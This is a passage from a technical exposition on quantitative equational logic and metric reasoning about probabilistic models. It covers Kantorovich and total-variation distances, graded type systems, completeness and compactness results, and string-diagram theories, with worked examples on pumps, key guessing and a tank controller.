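and every such pair is at distance 1 from (0, 0). The outputs are therefore 2ε − ε² apart. With ε = 0.1, a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.19.

A cleverer metric on pairs would not help as long as discarding an output is nonexpansive too. Suppose that copying and discarding are both nonexpansive. Copying 0 and ε produces (0, 0) and (ε, ε), so these pairs are at most ε apart. Any pair that contains a 1 must be at least 1 away from (0, 0), because discarding the other coordinate leaves 1 and 0. The two independent runs of f then turn a distance of at most ε into one of at least 2ε − ε², which is larger for every ε strictly between 0 and 1. So at least one of the three operations has to stretch distances:

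| Metric on pairs | Copying | Independent product of nonexpansive maps | Discarding one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Doubles distances | Nonexpansive | Nonexpansive |
| Maximum | Nonexpansive | Can stretch ε to 2ε − ε² | Nonexpansive |
| Average | Nonexpansive | Nonexpansive | Can double distances |

Fritz and Perrone choose the sum metric in their work on the Kantorovich monad. This monad takes a metric space X to the space PX of probability distributions on X, with the Kantorovich distance. It has two structure maps, both nonexpansive. One sends each point to the distribution concentrated there, and the other averages a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. To compose two stochastic maps f and g, we apply g to the random output of f, which gives a distribution over distributions, and then average it. The composite is therefore nonexpansive if f and g are.

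*Bimonoidal Structure of Probability Monads* (2018) proves that forming the independent product of two distributions and taking the marginals of a joint distribution are both nonexpansive under the sum metric. It notes that under the maximum metric, forming the product still has a finite Lipschitz constant but is not nonexpansive in general. This is because, when we couple each coordinate separately, the expected sum of the two distances equals the sum of the expected distances, but the expected maximum can exceed the maximum of the expected distances.

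Fritz and Perrone use the average metric on lists of n sample readings, so that writing every reading down twice does not change the distance between two lists. If the order of the readings doesn't matter, the distance between two samples is the smallest average distance over all ways to pair up their readings, and this equals the Kantorovich distance between the corresponding distributions. They show that every distribution in PX is a limit of distributions that come from such samples.

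Under the sum metric, nonexpansive stochastic maps can be composed in sequence and in parallel, and their outputs can be discarded, but the copy map is not nonexpansive. These maps therefore do not form a Markov category, which limits reasoning with string diagrams. To use copying safely, a modeller has to count how many times each value or component appears.

### Type systems that count uses

Programming languages can automate this count. In 2010, Reed and Pierce published Fuzz, a language they designed for differential privacy, which requires that a published result barely change when one person's data changes. The type of a function in Fuzz includes a bound on its Lipschitz constant, which the type checker verifies by adding up the uses of each input. The function x + x uses x twice, so it has a constant of 2. Composing functions with constants r and s gives a function with a constant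 of at most rs. Fuzz also has a type for random outputs, with a distance based on ratios of probabilities. Its successors extend the method to other distances between distributions.

Dahlqvist and Neves (2021), in *An Internal Language for Categories Enriched over Generalised Metric Spaces*, connect this kind of counting to metric-enriched categories. They label each equation in the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions, with the largest distance allowed between its two sides. They begin with the linear version, in which a program must use every variable exactly once. If two functions are at most *a* apart and their arguments are at most *b* apart, the results are at most *a* + *b* apart. They prove that their rules are sound and complete for metric-enriched categories with parallel composition and function spaces, meaning that the rules can derive a labelled equation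 exactly when it holds in every model.

One example compares two random walks on the real line. At each call, a walk either takes a normally distributed step or returns to the origin. One walk returns with probability p and the other with probability q. The rules and a single axiom about biased coins imply that the walks are at most |p − q| apart per call. If p = 0.10 and q = 0.12, the bound is 0.02. The proof requires no calculations with distributions on the whole real line, and it needs no Lipschitz constants because the distance is total variation.

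The restriction to a single use rules out many ordinary programs. Dahlqvist and Neves (2023), in *A Complete V-Equational System for Graded λ-Calculus*, relax it and illustrate the difficulty of doing so with two functions that delay a computation by one second and by two seconds. The functions are 1 second apart. A program that applies its argument twice produces total delays of 2 seconds and 4 seconds, which doubles the distance. The ordinary λ-calculus lets a program use its argument any number of times, so no rule can guarantee that passing two functions to the same program gives results as close together as the functions were.

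They solve this by attaching a number, called a grade, to the type of each reusable value. A function with grade 2 is available for exactly two uses, and giving it that grade doubles its distance from other functions, so the two delay functions are now 1 + 1 = 2 seconds apart. The type checker rejects a program that uses a function more often than its grade allows. Copying splits the grade, so a value with grade 5 can become one copy with grade 2 and another with grade 3. Copying is nonexpansive again under the sum metric once the input distances have been doubled.

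A grade has to be known before the program runs. This is no problem for a diagram with ten pump boxes, because the boxes can be counted in advance. But if a planner computes during a run how many more simulations to request, there is no fixed count to put in a type.

### What happens without a limit

Crubillé and Dal Lago study what happens to distances when programs may be copied freely. Their context distance between two programs is the largest difference in the probability of an observable result that any surrounding program can produce. In *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms* (2015), which deals mainly with programs that use each argument at most once, they show how copying can increase this distance. Suppose one program always returns "true" and another returns "true" or "false" with equal probability. In a single run, their probabilities of returning "true" differ by 1/2. But a surrounding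 program can run its argument n times and return "false" if any of the runs does. It never returns "false" when given the first program, but does so with probability 1 − 1/2^n when given the second, which tends to 1 as n grows.

A small initial difference only makes the test slower. If the second program returns "false" with probability 0.01, then 459 runs have a 99% chance of revealing the difference. Crubillé and Dal Lago observe that this reasoning extends to any two inequivalent programs that always terminate. The distance between them is 1, so the metric is trivial and shows only whether two programs are equivalent, not how close they are.

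Here, copying a program means running it again with fresh randomness, not copying the output of one run. The distance becomes trivial because the number of fresh runs has no limit.

*Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms* (Crubillé and Dal Lago, 2017), which studies the general case, shows that programs that may fail to terminate behave differently. If the surrounding program can observe only termination, the distance between a program that never terminates and one that terminates half the time stays at 1/2 however many copies are available. This is because a surrounding program that waits for a copy that never finishes cannot go on to use the others.

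In between, copying can help a little. If two programs terminate with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, running n copies of each in sequence and waiting for all of them to finish separates the programs by 0.9^n − 0.8^n. The difference is 0.1 for one copy, rises to 0.27 for six and then falls. Other surrounding programs might separate them further, and Crubillé and Dal Lago stress that it is hard to tell how far the amplification can go.

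They prove that the distance becomes trivial again if the language can run two copies in parallel and continue as soon as either finishes, or if every program is sure to terminate. A component of a world model is normally sure to terminate, since a simulation step has to return a next state. For such components, this distance stays informative only if the number of runs is limited.

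## Equations that hold up to a stated error

The proofs so far worked directly with distributions, by finding a coupling, averaging a cost, or replacing one map at a time. Someone checking a large model would rather rewrite expressions by fixed rules and add up the errors along the way. Dahlqvist and Neves give such rules for programs that pass functions to one another. *Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning* (Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin, 2016) introduced a simpler system with only operations and equations between them, and *Quantitative Equational Logic* (Bacci, Mardare and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

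### Terms, equations and algebras

A term is an expression made of variables, constants and operations. The main operation in this section is x +_e y, which means "x with probability e, otherwise y". A quantitative equation s =_ε t means that the terms s and t are at distance at most ε. The ε is only an upper bound, so x =_0.01 y can hold even when x and y are equal.

A conditional quantitative equation puts hypotheses to the left of the sign ⊢ and a conclusion to the right. For example,

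x =_ε y ⊢ f(x) =_δ f(y), where δ = ε/2,

states that f at least halves distances. In a quantitative equational theory, the hypotheses may compare only variables, not longer terms.

A quantitative algebra is a metric space with a function for each operation. Distances may be infinite, and each function must be nonexpansive, meaning that if every argument changes by at most ε, so does the result. The error in the result is therefore bounded by the largest error in the arguments, not their sum. This is right for x +_e y, where only one alternative happens, as in Lobbia and colleagues' form of parallel composition. An algebra satisfies a conditional equation if the conclusion holds for every choice of values that makes the hypotheses true.

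### The rules of deduction

Seven rules do most of the work:

| Rule | From | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | nothing | t =_0 t |
| Symmetry | s =_ε t | t =_ε s |
| Triangle | s =_ε t and t =_δ u | s =_c u, where c = ε + δ |
| Weakening | s =_ε t | s =_δ t for any δ > ε |
| Nonexpansiveness | s =_ε t for each pair of matching arguments | the operation's two results are also within ε |
| Substitution | a proved statement | the same statement with terms in place of its variables |
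| Limit | s =_δ t for every δ > ε | s =_ε t |

Two more rules let a proof use any of its own hypotheses and any earlier result whose hypotheses it establishes.

When every ε is 0, the first three rules and nonexpansiveness reduce to the ordinary laws of equality. For positive errors, the triangle rule replaces transitivity, so a chain of ten steps, each with error 0.01, gives a total error of 0.10. The limit rule has infinitely many premises.

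Bacci and colleagues illustrate the rules by replacing f(y) with y in the axiom for f, so that x =_ε y implies that f(x) and y are within ε/2. Since x =_0 x by reflexivity, the axiom gives f(x) =_0 x. By the triangle rule, any x and y within ε of each other are then also within ε/2. Repeating the argument gives ε/4, ε/8 and so on, and the limit rule gives x =_0 y. If all distances are finite, the only non-empty space that satisfies the axiom has a single point. A modeller who wrote this axiom by mistake could wrongly conclude that any two models agree.

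These rules are sound and complete in the same sense as those of Dahlqvist and Neves. The statements provable from a set of axioms are exactly those that hold in every quantitative algebra satisfying the axioms. Checking the rules one at a time shows soundness, which means that every provable statement holds. To prove the converse, completeness, Bacci and colleagues build an algebra from the terms, in which the distance between two terms is the smallest ε provable from the axioms. The limit rule ensures that this smallest ε exists. A statement without hypotheses that holds in every such algebra holds in this one, so it has a proof. For a conditional statement, they treat the variables as constants and add the hypotheses to the axioms.

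Completeness concerns what holds in *all* algebras satisfying the axioms. If two pump models are close for a reason not included in the axioms, their closeness cannot be derived using the rules.

### Axioms for mixing outcomes

Probability enters through four axioms, which Stone published in 1949:

- x +_1 y =_0 x;
- x +_e x =_0 x (idempotence);
- x +_e y =_0 y +_d x, where d = 1 − e (skew commutativity);
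- (x +_e y) +_d z =_0 x +_a (y +_b z), where e and d are less than 1, a = de and b = d(1 − e)/(1 − de) (skew associativity).

The last axiom regroups three alternatives. On both sides, x has probability de, y has probability d(1 − e) and z has probability 1 − d. The number b is the probability of y given that x is not chosen.

Algebras that satisfy these axioms are called convex or barycentric algebras. None of the axioms involves a positive distance. The axioms also hold if x +_e y means "the worse of x and y" for every e strictly between 0 and 1, so +_e need not describe chance.

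For total variation, Mardare and colleagues add one axiom, called left invariance:

x +_e z =_e y +_e z.

Two mixtures that differ only in a part of weight e, which is x in one and y in the other, are at most e apart, whatever x and y are. This axiom rules out interpreting a mixture as the worse of its two parts. With x = OK, y = failed and the shared part z = OK, that interpretation would make the first mixture OK and the second failed for every e, but the axiom requires the distance between them to shrink to zero with e.

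For the Kantorovich distance, the extra axiom is called interpolation:

x =_ε y, x′ =_δ y′ ⊢ x +_e x′ =_c y +_e y′, where c = eε + (1 − e)δ.

The nonexpansiveness rule bounds the error only by the larger of ε and δ, whereas the interpolation axiom bounds it by their weighted average, eε + (1 − e)δ. If the bound is changed to the p-th root of eε^p + (1 − e)δ^p, the axiom yields the p-Wasserstein distance, which gives more weight to long moves when p > 1.

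If no two points are more than 1 apart, left invariance follows from interpolation with ε = 1 for the parts that differ and δ = 0 for the part the mixtures share.

### The pump's first column, line by line

From an OK pump, the reference map P gives OK +_0.98 deg and the simplified map Q gives OK +_0.97 deg, where "deg" stands for degraded. Both distributions contain at least 0.97 of OK and 0.02 of degraded, so they share a part of weight 0.99. Scaled up to a full distribution, the shared part is

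ρ = OK +_r deg, where r = 97/99.

The remaining 0.01 is OK under P and degraded under Q. The derivation also uses the weights a = 1/98, b = 1/3 and c = 2/99.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OK +_0.98 deg =_0 (OK +_a OK) +_0.98 deg | Idempotence, inside the mixture by nonexpansiveness |
| 2 | (OK +_a OK) +_0.98 deg =_0 OK +_0.01 ρ | Skew associativity |
| 3 | OK +_0.01 ρ =_0.01 deg +_0.01 ρ | Left invariance |
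| 4 | deg +_0.01 ρ =_0 deg +_0.01 (deg +_c OK) | Skew commutativity, inside the mixture by nonexpansiveness |
| 5 | deg +_0.01 (deg +_c OK) =_0 (deg +_b deg) +_0.03 OK | Skew associativity |
| 6 | (deg +_b deg) +_0.03 OK =_0 deg +_0.03 OK | Idempotence, inside the mixture by nonexpansiveness |
| 7 | deg +_0.03 OK =_0 OK +_0.97 deg | Skew commutativity |
| 8 | OK +_0.98 deg =_0.01 OK +_0.97 deg | Triangle rule on lines 1 to 7 |

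Only line 3 has a positive error. The other lines rearrange the two distributions until they have the same form.

The method works for any two distributions on finitely many outcomes. Mardare and colleagues prove a splitting lemma, which states that two distributions at total variation distance e can be written as μ +_e ρ and ν +_e ρ, with the same ρ in both. Left invariance then gives a bound of e. No derivation can give a smaller bound, because distributions with the total variation distance satisfy all the axioms and the rules are sound.

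Interpolation gives a different answer for the third model of the previous section, which sends an OK pump to (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). Bacci and colleagues state this axiom for distances of at most 1, so we rescale to place OK at 0, degraded at 0.5 and failed at 1. The third model's distribution is failed +_0.01 ρ, and P's is OK +_0.01 ρ. OK and failed are 1 apart, so the bound is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. For Q, the differing part moves only from OK to degraded, so the bound is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. On the earlier scale, where failed was at 2, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.01, which match the distances from the transport plans.

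### Distributions as free algebras

The free algebra on a set of generators consists of all terms built from those generators, where two terms count as the same element if the axioms prove that they are at distance 0. The distance between two elements is the smallest ε for which the axioms prove that they are within ε of each other, so the free algebra has no equalities or bounds beyond those the axioms force. If the generators already have distances between them, these become extra axioms. For example, if the generators OK and deg are at distance 0.5, the extra axiom is OK =_0.5 deg.

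Mardare and colleagues prove that the free algebra on a set M for Stone's axioms and left invariance consists of the finitely supported probability distributions on M, with the total variation distance. If interpolation replaces left invariance and M is a metric space with distances of at most 1, the free algebra has the same elements but the Kantorovich distance. Neither set of axioms involves events, couplings or transport plans.

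The theorem is useful in practice because nonexpansive maps can be extended from the generators to the whole free algebra. If the target is an algebra that satisfies the axioms, exactly one extension is nonexpansive and preserves the operations. For example, the earlier repair bills of between £0 and £5,000 become numbers from 0 to 1 when measured in units of £5,000. The numbers from 0 to 1, with +_e as the weighted average, satisfy left invariance and Stone's axioms. The extension sends each distribution to its expected bill. Since it is nonexpansive, the expected bills under P and Q differ by at most £50, as found earlier.

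A tank's level can take infinitely many values, so distributions on finitely many outcomes are not enough. Bacci and colleagues therefore add the limits of all sequences whose members get arbitrarily close to one another. For the Kantorovich axioms over a complete separable metric space with distances of at most 1, the result contains every probability distribution on the space. The axioms still hold after the limits are added because the bound in the interpolation axiom depends continuously on the distances in its hypotheses.

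An axiom with a fixed threshold may hold in a space but fail in its completion. One example is the space [0, 1) ∪ (3, 4] with f as the identity function. Any two points within 2 of each other lie in the same interval, so they are also within 1 of each other, and the axiom x =_2 y ⊢ f(x) =_1 f(y) holds. Completing the space adds the limits 1 and 3, which are exactly 2 apart, so the axiom fails.

### Sums and tensors of theories

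A model usually needs more than one kind of operation. The sum of two theories has the operations and axioms of both, with no further axioms connecting them. *An algebraic theory of Markov processes* (Bacci, Mardare and colleagues, 2018) combines the Kantorovich axioms in this way with operations that shrink distances by a fixed factor. An element of the resulting free algebra is a distribution over finished results and operations still to be carried out on further elements. Such an element describes a process that makes random choices as it runs, and this construction is the basis for distances between Markov chains.

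The tensor of two theories also requires every operation of one theory to commute with every operation of the other. Suppose wait(x) means "do nothing for one step, then x", and shrinks distances by a factor of 0.9 because later differences matter less. The tensor includes the equation

wait(x +_e y) =_0 wait(x) +_e wait(y),

so it makes no difference whether a coin is tossed after the wait or before it.

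In the sum, the two sides can differ. Suppose x and y are 1 apart and the coin is fair. The mixture is 0.5 from both x and y, and after a wait these distances are 0.45. Idempotence lets us write the left side as a fair mixture of two copies of itself, so interpolation bounds the distance between the two sides by 0.45, which is also their exact distance in the free algebra. The tensor is the right choice if nothing can react to the coin during the wait. If a controller might react to the result, treating the two sides as equal would hide a real difference between the processes.

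Combining unknown choice with chance needs a different connecting axiom. Let x ∨ y mean "either x or y", with no probabilities attached. If ∨ obeys its usual laws and the error in x ∨ y is at most the larger of the errors in x and y, the free algebra consists of finite sets with the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. To add chance, one can let mixing distribute over ∨, so that (x ∨ y) +_e z equals (x +_e z) ∨ (y +_e z). This theory describes convex sets of distributions, and its distance applies the Hausdorff construction to the Kantorovich distance, as Mio (2025) notes in *Compact Quantitative Theories of Convex Algebras*. It can be used to model a pump whose failure probability depends on an operator's unknown decision.

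### What the equations cannot express

An algebra with only one element satisfies every quantitative equation, because its only distance is 0, so no set of these equations can guarantee a positive distance between two terms. They can prove that a model is within 0.01 of its reference, but not that it is at least 0.005 away. Proving a lower bound requires a particular algebra in which the distance is that large, as in the pump example, which used the total variation distance.

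Birkhoff's theorem states that a class of ordinary algebras can be defined by equations exactly when it is closed under subalgebras, products and images under structure-preserving maps. The theorem fails for quantitative algebras. For example, the conditional equation x =_0.5 y ⊢ x =_0 y states that distinct points are more than 0.5 apart. Two points at distance 1 satisfy it, but a nonexpansive map can move them to distance 0.4, where they do not, so the class it defines is not closed under images. Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin, in *On the Axiomatizability of Quantitative Algebras*, classify theories by the form of their hypotheses and prove replacements for Birkhoff's theorem.

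The requirement that every operation be nonexpansive is a more serious restriction for composed models. Let worse(x, y) be the worse of two independent pumps' states. If both pumps start OK, replacing P with Q changes each argument by 0.01 in total variation but changes the result by 0.0195, as it did for the pair of states. The definition of a quantitative algebra allows the result to change by at most 0.01, so it excludes this operation, even though an engineer would want it.

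### Operations that stretch distances

Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli remove the restriction by making nonexpansiveness an optional axiom. In their framework, which Mio uses and describes, a distance is any function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each ordered pair of points. Symmetry, the triangle inequality and nonexpansiveness can all be added as quantitative equations when they hold. For worse, a suitable axiom is

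x =_ε y, x′ =_δ y′ ⊢ worse(x, x′) =_c worse(y, y′), where c = ε + δ,

with c capped at 1. It gives a bound of 0.02 for the two pumps. In the same way, a step of the pump under the Kantorovich distance can have an axiom that multiplies the error by 1.05, its Lipschitz constant.

With this freedom, a modeller can no longer replace part of a term by something within ε and assume that the whole changes by at most ε. Each operation needs its own axiom relating the error in its output to the error in its input, since without one a bound on the input error gives no useful bound on the output error. Terms at distance 0 need not be equal either, so the framework has separate statements s = t for equality and s =_0 t for distance 0. Before applying an axiom to particular terms, one must also prove that those terms are as close as its hypotheses require.

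The framework also allows infinite distances, so it can handle measures that are not metrics, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A short list of axioms that captures the divergence still has to be found in each case. A term has only one output, so equations between diagrams with several outputs require a further change to the framework.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof that uses the limit rule can have infinitely many branches, and a computer cannot store or check such a proof directly. It might seem harmless to stop early, since a proof that two models are within 0.010001 is almost as good as a proof that they are within 0.01. But Bacci and colleagues give an example where stopping early loses much more. It has two constants, a and b, and three axioms:

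- a =_2 b;
- if x and y are within 1 + ε, they are within 1 + ε/2;
- x =_1 y ⊢ f(x) =_0 f(y).

Ten uses of the second axiom prove that a and b are within 1 + 1/1,024. More uses bring the bound closer to 1, but no finite number of them reaches it. The limit rule gives the bound of 1, and the third axiom then gives f(a) =_0 f(b). Without the limit rule, every provable bound on the distance between f(a) and f(b) is greater than 1, although the true distance is 0. The proof needs the limit rule in the middle because a later step requires a bound of exactly 1.

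Every complete proof system for quantitative algebra needs at least one infinitary rule, but particular theories can do without such rules. Mio calls a theory compact if each of its consequences has a finite proof, and showed in a November 2025 paper that the Kantorovich axioms are compact.

The proof treats a coupling as a recipe for rewriting. From an OK pump, the best coupling of P with the third model keeps 0.97 at OK, keeps 0.02 at degraded and moves 0.01 from OK to failed. Both distributions can therefore be written as mixtures of three parts with the same weights. Stone's axioms justify this rewriting in finitely many steps, and repeated interpolation then gives

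0.97 × 0 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

In the same way, every coupling gives a finite proof that the two distributions are within its expected distance of each other. The Kantorovich distance is the infimum of these expected distances. The couplings of two distributions on finitely many outcomes form a closed and bounded set, and the expected distance varies continuously over it, so some coupling attains the minimum. The exact distance therefore has a finite proof, whereas it would need the limit rule if no coupling attained the infimum. Mio extends the argument to the p-Wasserstein distances and a few others, and reports that similar methods work for the Hausdorff distance.

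For total variation, the splitting lemma takes the place of the best coupling and gives a finite proof of the exact distance between any two distributions on finitely many outcomes, like the eight-line proof for the pump. Bacci and colleagues also show that restricting the errors to rational numbers loses nothing essential, since the rational statements of any theory generate the rest. If the weights in a model are also rational, a program can check such a proof with exact arithmetic.

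Mio's framework makes the axioms for distances optional, and compactness fails even for the familiar axioms of reflexivity, symmetry and the triangle inequality on their own. In one example, there are two points, 0 and 0′, and for every ε > 0 a further point at distance at most ε from both. By the triangle inequality, 0 and 0′ are within 2ε of each other for each ε, but proving that their distance is 0 requires the limit rule. The example needs infinitely many hypotheses, because with finitely many points the best bound from the triangle inequality is the length of a shortest path, and a finite proof can derive that bound by adding the distances along the path.

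*Compact Quantitative Equational Theories as Monad Restrictions* (Mio and Riba, October 2026) gives a general characterisation of compact theories. It compares two constructions of free algebras, one that uses all the axioms and rules and one that leaves out everything infinitary, so that its results might violate the limit rule. The paper proves that a theory is compact exactly when the two constructions agree, in a way that respects the operations, on every space that satisfies the full rules for distances. This turns a question about all possible proofs into one about free algebras, which are often already known. It doesn't give a mechanical test for a list of axioms, because someone still has to work out both constructions.

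### When a small error has a disproportionate effect

Even when the rules determine the exact distance between two terms, that distance need not be proportional to the errors in the axioms. *Metric preservation under approximate algebraic laws* (Pandey, 2026) gives an example shaped like a ladder, with points a₀, a₁, a₂, … on one side and b₀, b₁, b₂, … on the other. The axioms place neighbours on the same side within ε of each other, and aₙ and bₙ within qⁿ, where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so the rungs get shorter further along the ladder. All other pairs are at most 1 apart.

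To get from a₀ to b₀, one can walk n steps along one side, cross a rung and walk back. The derived distance is the cheapest such route, which costs the infimum over n of 2nε + qⁿ. For q = 1/2:

| Permitted error ε | Best place to cross | Derived distance | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | n = 5 | 0.131 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | n = 12 | 0.00264 | 26 |
| 0.000001 | n = 18 | 0.0000398 | 40 |

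The distance tends to 0 as ε does, so it varies continuously. But the last column grows without limit, roughly in proportion to log(1/ε), so no constant K keeps the distance at most Kε for every ε. The earlier bound of kε for k uses of an inexact box is linear because k is fixed, but on the ladder, the route with the smallest total error uses the inexact axioms more times as ε shrinks.

Pandey's example has no operations and infinitely many axioms about particular points. Whether a finite list of general axioms can produce the same behaviour is still open.

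## Equations up to an error between string diagrams

The expression same(x, x) is true when its two arguments are equal. If x is a number, the expression is always true. If x is the roll of a die, the result depends on whether one roll is copied or the die is rolled twice, in which case the two values agree only one time in six.

The rules for ordinary terms cannot express this distinction, because they allow a variable to appear any number of times and any term to replace it. In categorical language, they require copying to commute with every map, so that running f and copying the output is the same as copying the input and running f on each copy. Discarding must also commute with every map. By a theorem of Fox, these two conditions characterise cartesian categories, which are the categories that model ordinary terms. Deterministic functions satisfy both conditions, but a die satisfies only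 the condition on discarding, which is the one Markov categories keep.

### Theories whose terms are diagrams

Lobbia and colleagues, with support from the Safeguarded AI programme, use string diagrams as terms. A monoidal theory starts with a list of boxes, each with a fixed number of input and output wires. Its terms are all the diagrams built from these boxes, plain wires and crossings. We write f ; g for "f, then g" and f ⊗ g for f and g in parallel. There are no variables, so nothing is copied unless the diagram contains a copy box. The axioms of a quantitative monoidal theory are exact equations f = g and quantitative equations f =_ε g between diagrams with matching inputs and outputs.

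The reflexivity, triangle, weakening and limit rules carry over from ordinary terms, and symmetry is optional. Two further rules cover composition. If f =_ε f′ and g =_δ g′, then

- f ; g =_c f′ ; g′;
- f ⊗ g =_c f′ ⊗ g′.

In each rule, c can be either the sum ε + δ or the larger of ε and δ. The two rules need not use the same option, so with the choice about symmetry there are eight possible systems. The maximum gives smaller bounds, but it is sound only if errors combine that way. Under total variation, errors in sequence do not, as the earlier example with two coins showed.

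Each of the eight systems is complete, meaning that if a quantitative equation holds in every model of a theory, the rules can derive it from the axioms. Here a model is a category with distances in which the chosen rules hold, together with a choice of map for each box that makes all the axioms true. The proof follows the one for ordinary terms, with diagrams in place of terms.

If the error has only two possible values, a quantitative equation can express an ordering, such as "every outcome that f allows, g allows too". Lobbia and colleagues axiomatise this ordering for matrices, including matrices of zeros and ones that list possible outcomes without probabilities. By the composition rules, if every component of a model allows all the outcomes that its reference allows, then the whole model allows all the outcomes that the whole reference allows. This guarantee is cruder than a distance,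 but it does not weaken as the diagram grows.

### Total variation with one wire for each state

Their main probabilistic example axiomatises total variation on stochastic matrices. In these diagrams, each wire stands for one possible state, and a single token marks the state that occurs. The pump therefore needs three input wires and three output wires. Three kinds of box are enough to build every stochastic matrix:

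- a splitter, which sends the token down one of two wires, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ;
- a merge, which joins two wires into one;
- a wire that starts from nothing, for a state that the token never reaches.

For example, the first column of the reference map P is a splitter that sends a token from OK to OK with probability 0.98 and to degraded with probability 0.02.

The exact equations are Stone's axioms in diagram form. The only quantitative axiom is a version of left invariance. Under it, two splitters are at most λ apart if both send the token down a shared wire with probability 1 − λ and otherwise send it down different wires. For a single column, the derivation is the one given earlier for terms.

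To compare whole matrices, Lobbia and colleagues write each matrix as its columns side by side, followed by merges that join the wires for the same output state. The corresponding columns of P and the simplified map Q are 0.01, 0.01 and 0 apart. The parallel rule with the maximum gives 0.01, and the merges add no error, so P and Q are at most 0.01 apart, which is their true distance. The parallel rule with the sum would give 0.02, a correct bound but too large. This is why the theory adds errors in sequence but takes their maximum in parallel.

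### One case or both at once

The parallel composition in this theory is the direct sum, which places matrices A and B on the diagonal of a larger matrix and puts zeros everywhere else. If A describes a pump with three states and B a valve with two, their direct sum has 3 + 2 = 5 states, each either a pump state or a valve state. A plant that contains both the pump and the valve has 3 × 2 = 6 joint states, so it needs the independent product, which the earlier sections used as parallel composition.

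A modeller could still use the direct-sum language by drawing one wire for each joint state. But ten pumps with three states each would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 wires, and the diagram would no longer show which pumps are independent. It would be worse to read ⊗ as the independent product and keep the maximum rule, because the rule is then unsound, as in the earlier example with two independent pumps.

Di Giorgio and colleagues axiomatise total variation for the independent product. Each wire carries one bit, so several wires carry a bit string. The boxes are copy, discard, a coin that gives 1 with probability p, and an if-gate, which uses one bit to choose between two inputs. Combining these boxes can produce every stochastic map from bit strings to bit strings. Two wires can encode a three-state pump, leaving one of the four bit patterns unused. If the reference and the model behave differently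 on that pattern, a state that never occurs could determine the worst-case distance, so the modeller should make them behave identically there.

Their system has the familiar reflexivity, symmetry, triangle and weakening rules, and any two maps of the same type are within 1. The remaining rules are:

| Change to the diagram | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Put an unchanged diagram before or after the inexact part | Stays at δ |
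| Run an unchanged diagram alongside | Stays at δ |
| Choose by an arbitrary input bit between two parts, each with error at most δ | At most δ |
| Choose by a coin with probability p between parts with errors δ and γ | At most pδ + (1 − p)γ |

When we replace two parts of a diagram one after the other, their errors add by the triangle rule, whether the parts are in sequence or in parallel. The last rule is the interpolation axiom in diagram form. No rule has infinitely many premises, so every derivation is finite.

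Di Giorgio and colleagues prove that these rules are sound and complete for maps between bit strings, meaning that every derivable bound is correct and the exact distance between any two maps is derivable. For completeness, suppose first that two maps have no inputs and are at distance λ. The exact equations are enough to split off their shared part, as in the earlier derivation for terms, and the coin rule then gives λ. If the maps have inputs, if-gates separate the possible inputs, and the rule for an arbitrary bit gives the largest distance over all of them.

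(The printed proof matches outputs one bit at a time instead, and its formula can overstate the distance. Suppose f gives 11 or 00 with equal probability, and g gives 11 or 10 with equal probability. They are 1/2 apart, but the formula gives 3/4. Using the shared part repairs the proof, so the theorem stands.)

Di Giorgio and colleagues point out that different derivations can give better or worse bounds. For the same pair of maps, matching on the first bit gives a valid bound of 3/4, and first separating out the shared outcome 11 improves it to 1/2.

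### Guessing a random key

The coin rule can also shrink an error as a process gets longer. Di Giorgio and colleagues use it to show that a guess at a random key almost never succeeds.

They begin by comparing two processes that generate k bits, each equal to 1 with probability p, and output them together with a check bit. In the first process, the check bit is 1 if all k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is always 0. They claim that the two processes are at most p^k apart.

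The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 the bound is 1, which always holds. Now suppose the bound holds for k bits, and add another bit. With probability p the new bit is 1, so the check bit keeps its earlier value and the processes are still at most p^k apart. With probability 1 − p the new bit is 0, so both check bits are 0 and the processes agree. The coin rule gives

p × p^k + (1 − p) × 0 = p^(k+1).

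This applies to guessing a fair random key of k bits. Each bit of the guess matches the corresponding bit of the key with probability 1/2, whatever the guessed bit is. The k comparisons therefore act as k fair coins, and the guess is correct exactly when they all give 1, so checking it differs from always answering "wrong" by at most 2^(−k). The argument requires the attacker to choose the guess without any information about the key.

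In cryptography, a probability is negligible if it tends to zero even when multiplied by any fixed power of k. This accounts for attackers who can make more attempts as the key gets longer. For k = 128, the bound is about 2.9 × 10^(−39), and multiplying it by 128³, or about two million, gives only 6.2 × 10^(−33).

A similar induction covers a bit that flips with probability p at each of k steps. If p is at least 1/2, each step is equivalent to flipping the bit with probability 2p − 1 and replacing it with a fair coin otherwise. The bit is therefore within (2p − 1)^k of a fair coin after k steps. For p = 0.9 and ten steps, this bound is about 0.11.

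### A sensor, a controller and a plant

A small control system shows how the rules work on a diagram with a copied wire. A tank's level is either high or low. A sensor S reads the level, and a controller C opens a drain if the reading is high and closes it otherwise. The plant H takes the drain setting and the current level and returns the next level. The current level therefore goes to two places, the sensor and the plant, and the diagram is

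copy ; ((S ; C) ⊗ id) ; H,

where id is the plain wire that carries the level past the sensor and the controller.

The model replaces S with S′ and H with H′, and its controller is exact:

| Probability | Situation | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "high" | Level high | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sensor reads "high" | Level low | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Next level is high | Level high, drain open | 0.05 | 0.03 |
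| Next level is high | Level high, drain closed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Next level is high | Level low, drain open | 0 | 0 |
| Next level is high | Level low, drain closed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The component errors are 0.01 for the sensor, 0 for the controller and 0.02 for the plant. The derivation replaces the sensor first and then the plant:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S =_0.01 S′ | Sensor error |
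| 2 | S ; C =_0.01 S′ ; C | Unchanged controller after the sensor |
| 3 | (S ; C) ⊗ id =_0.01 (S′ ; C) ⊗ id | Unchanged wire alongside |
| 4 | copy ; ((S ; C) ⊗ id) ; H =_0.01 copy ; ((S′ ; C) ⊗ id) ; H | Unchanged copy before, unchanged plant after |
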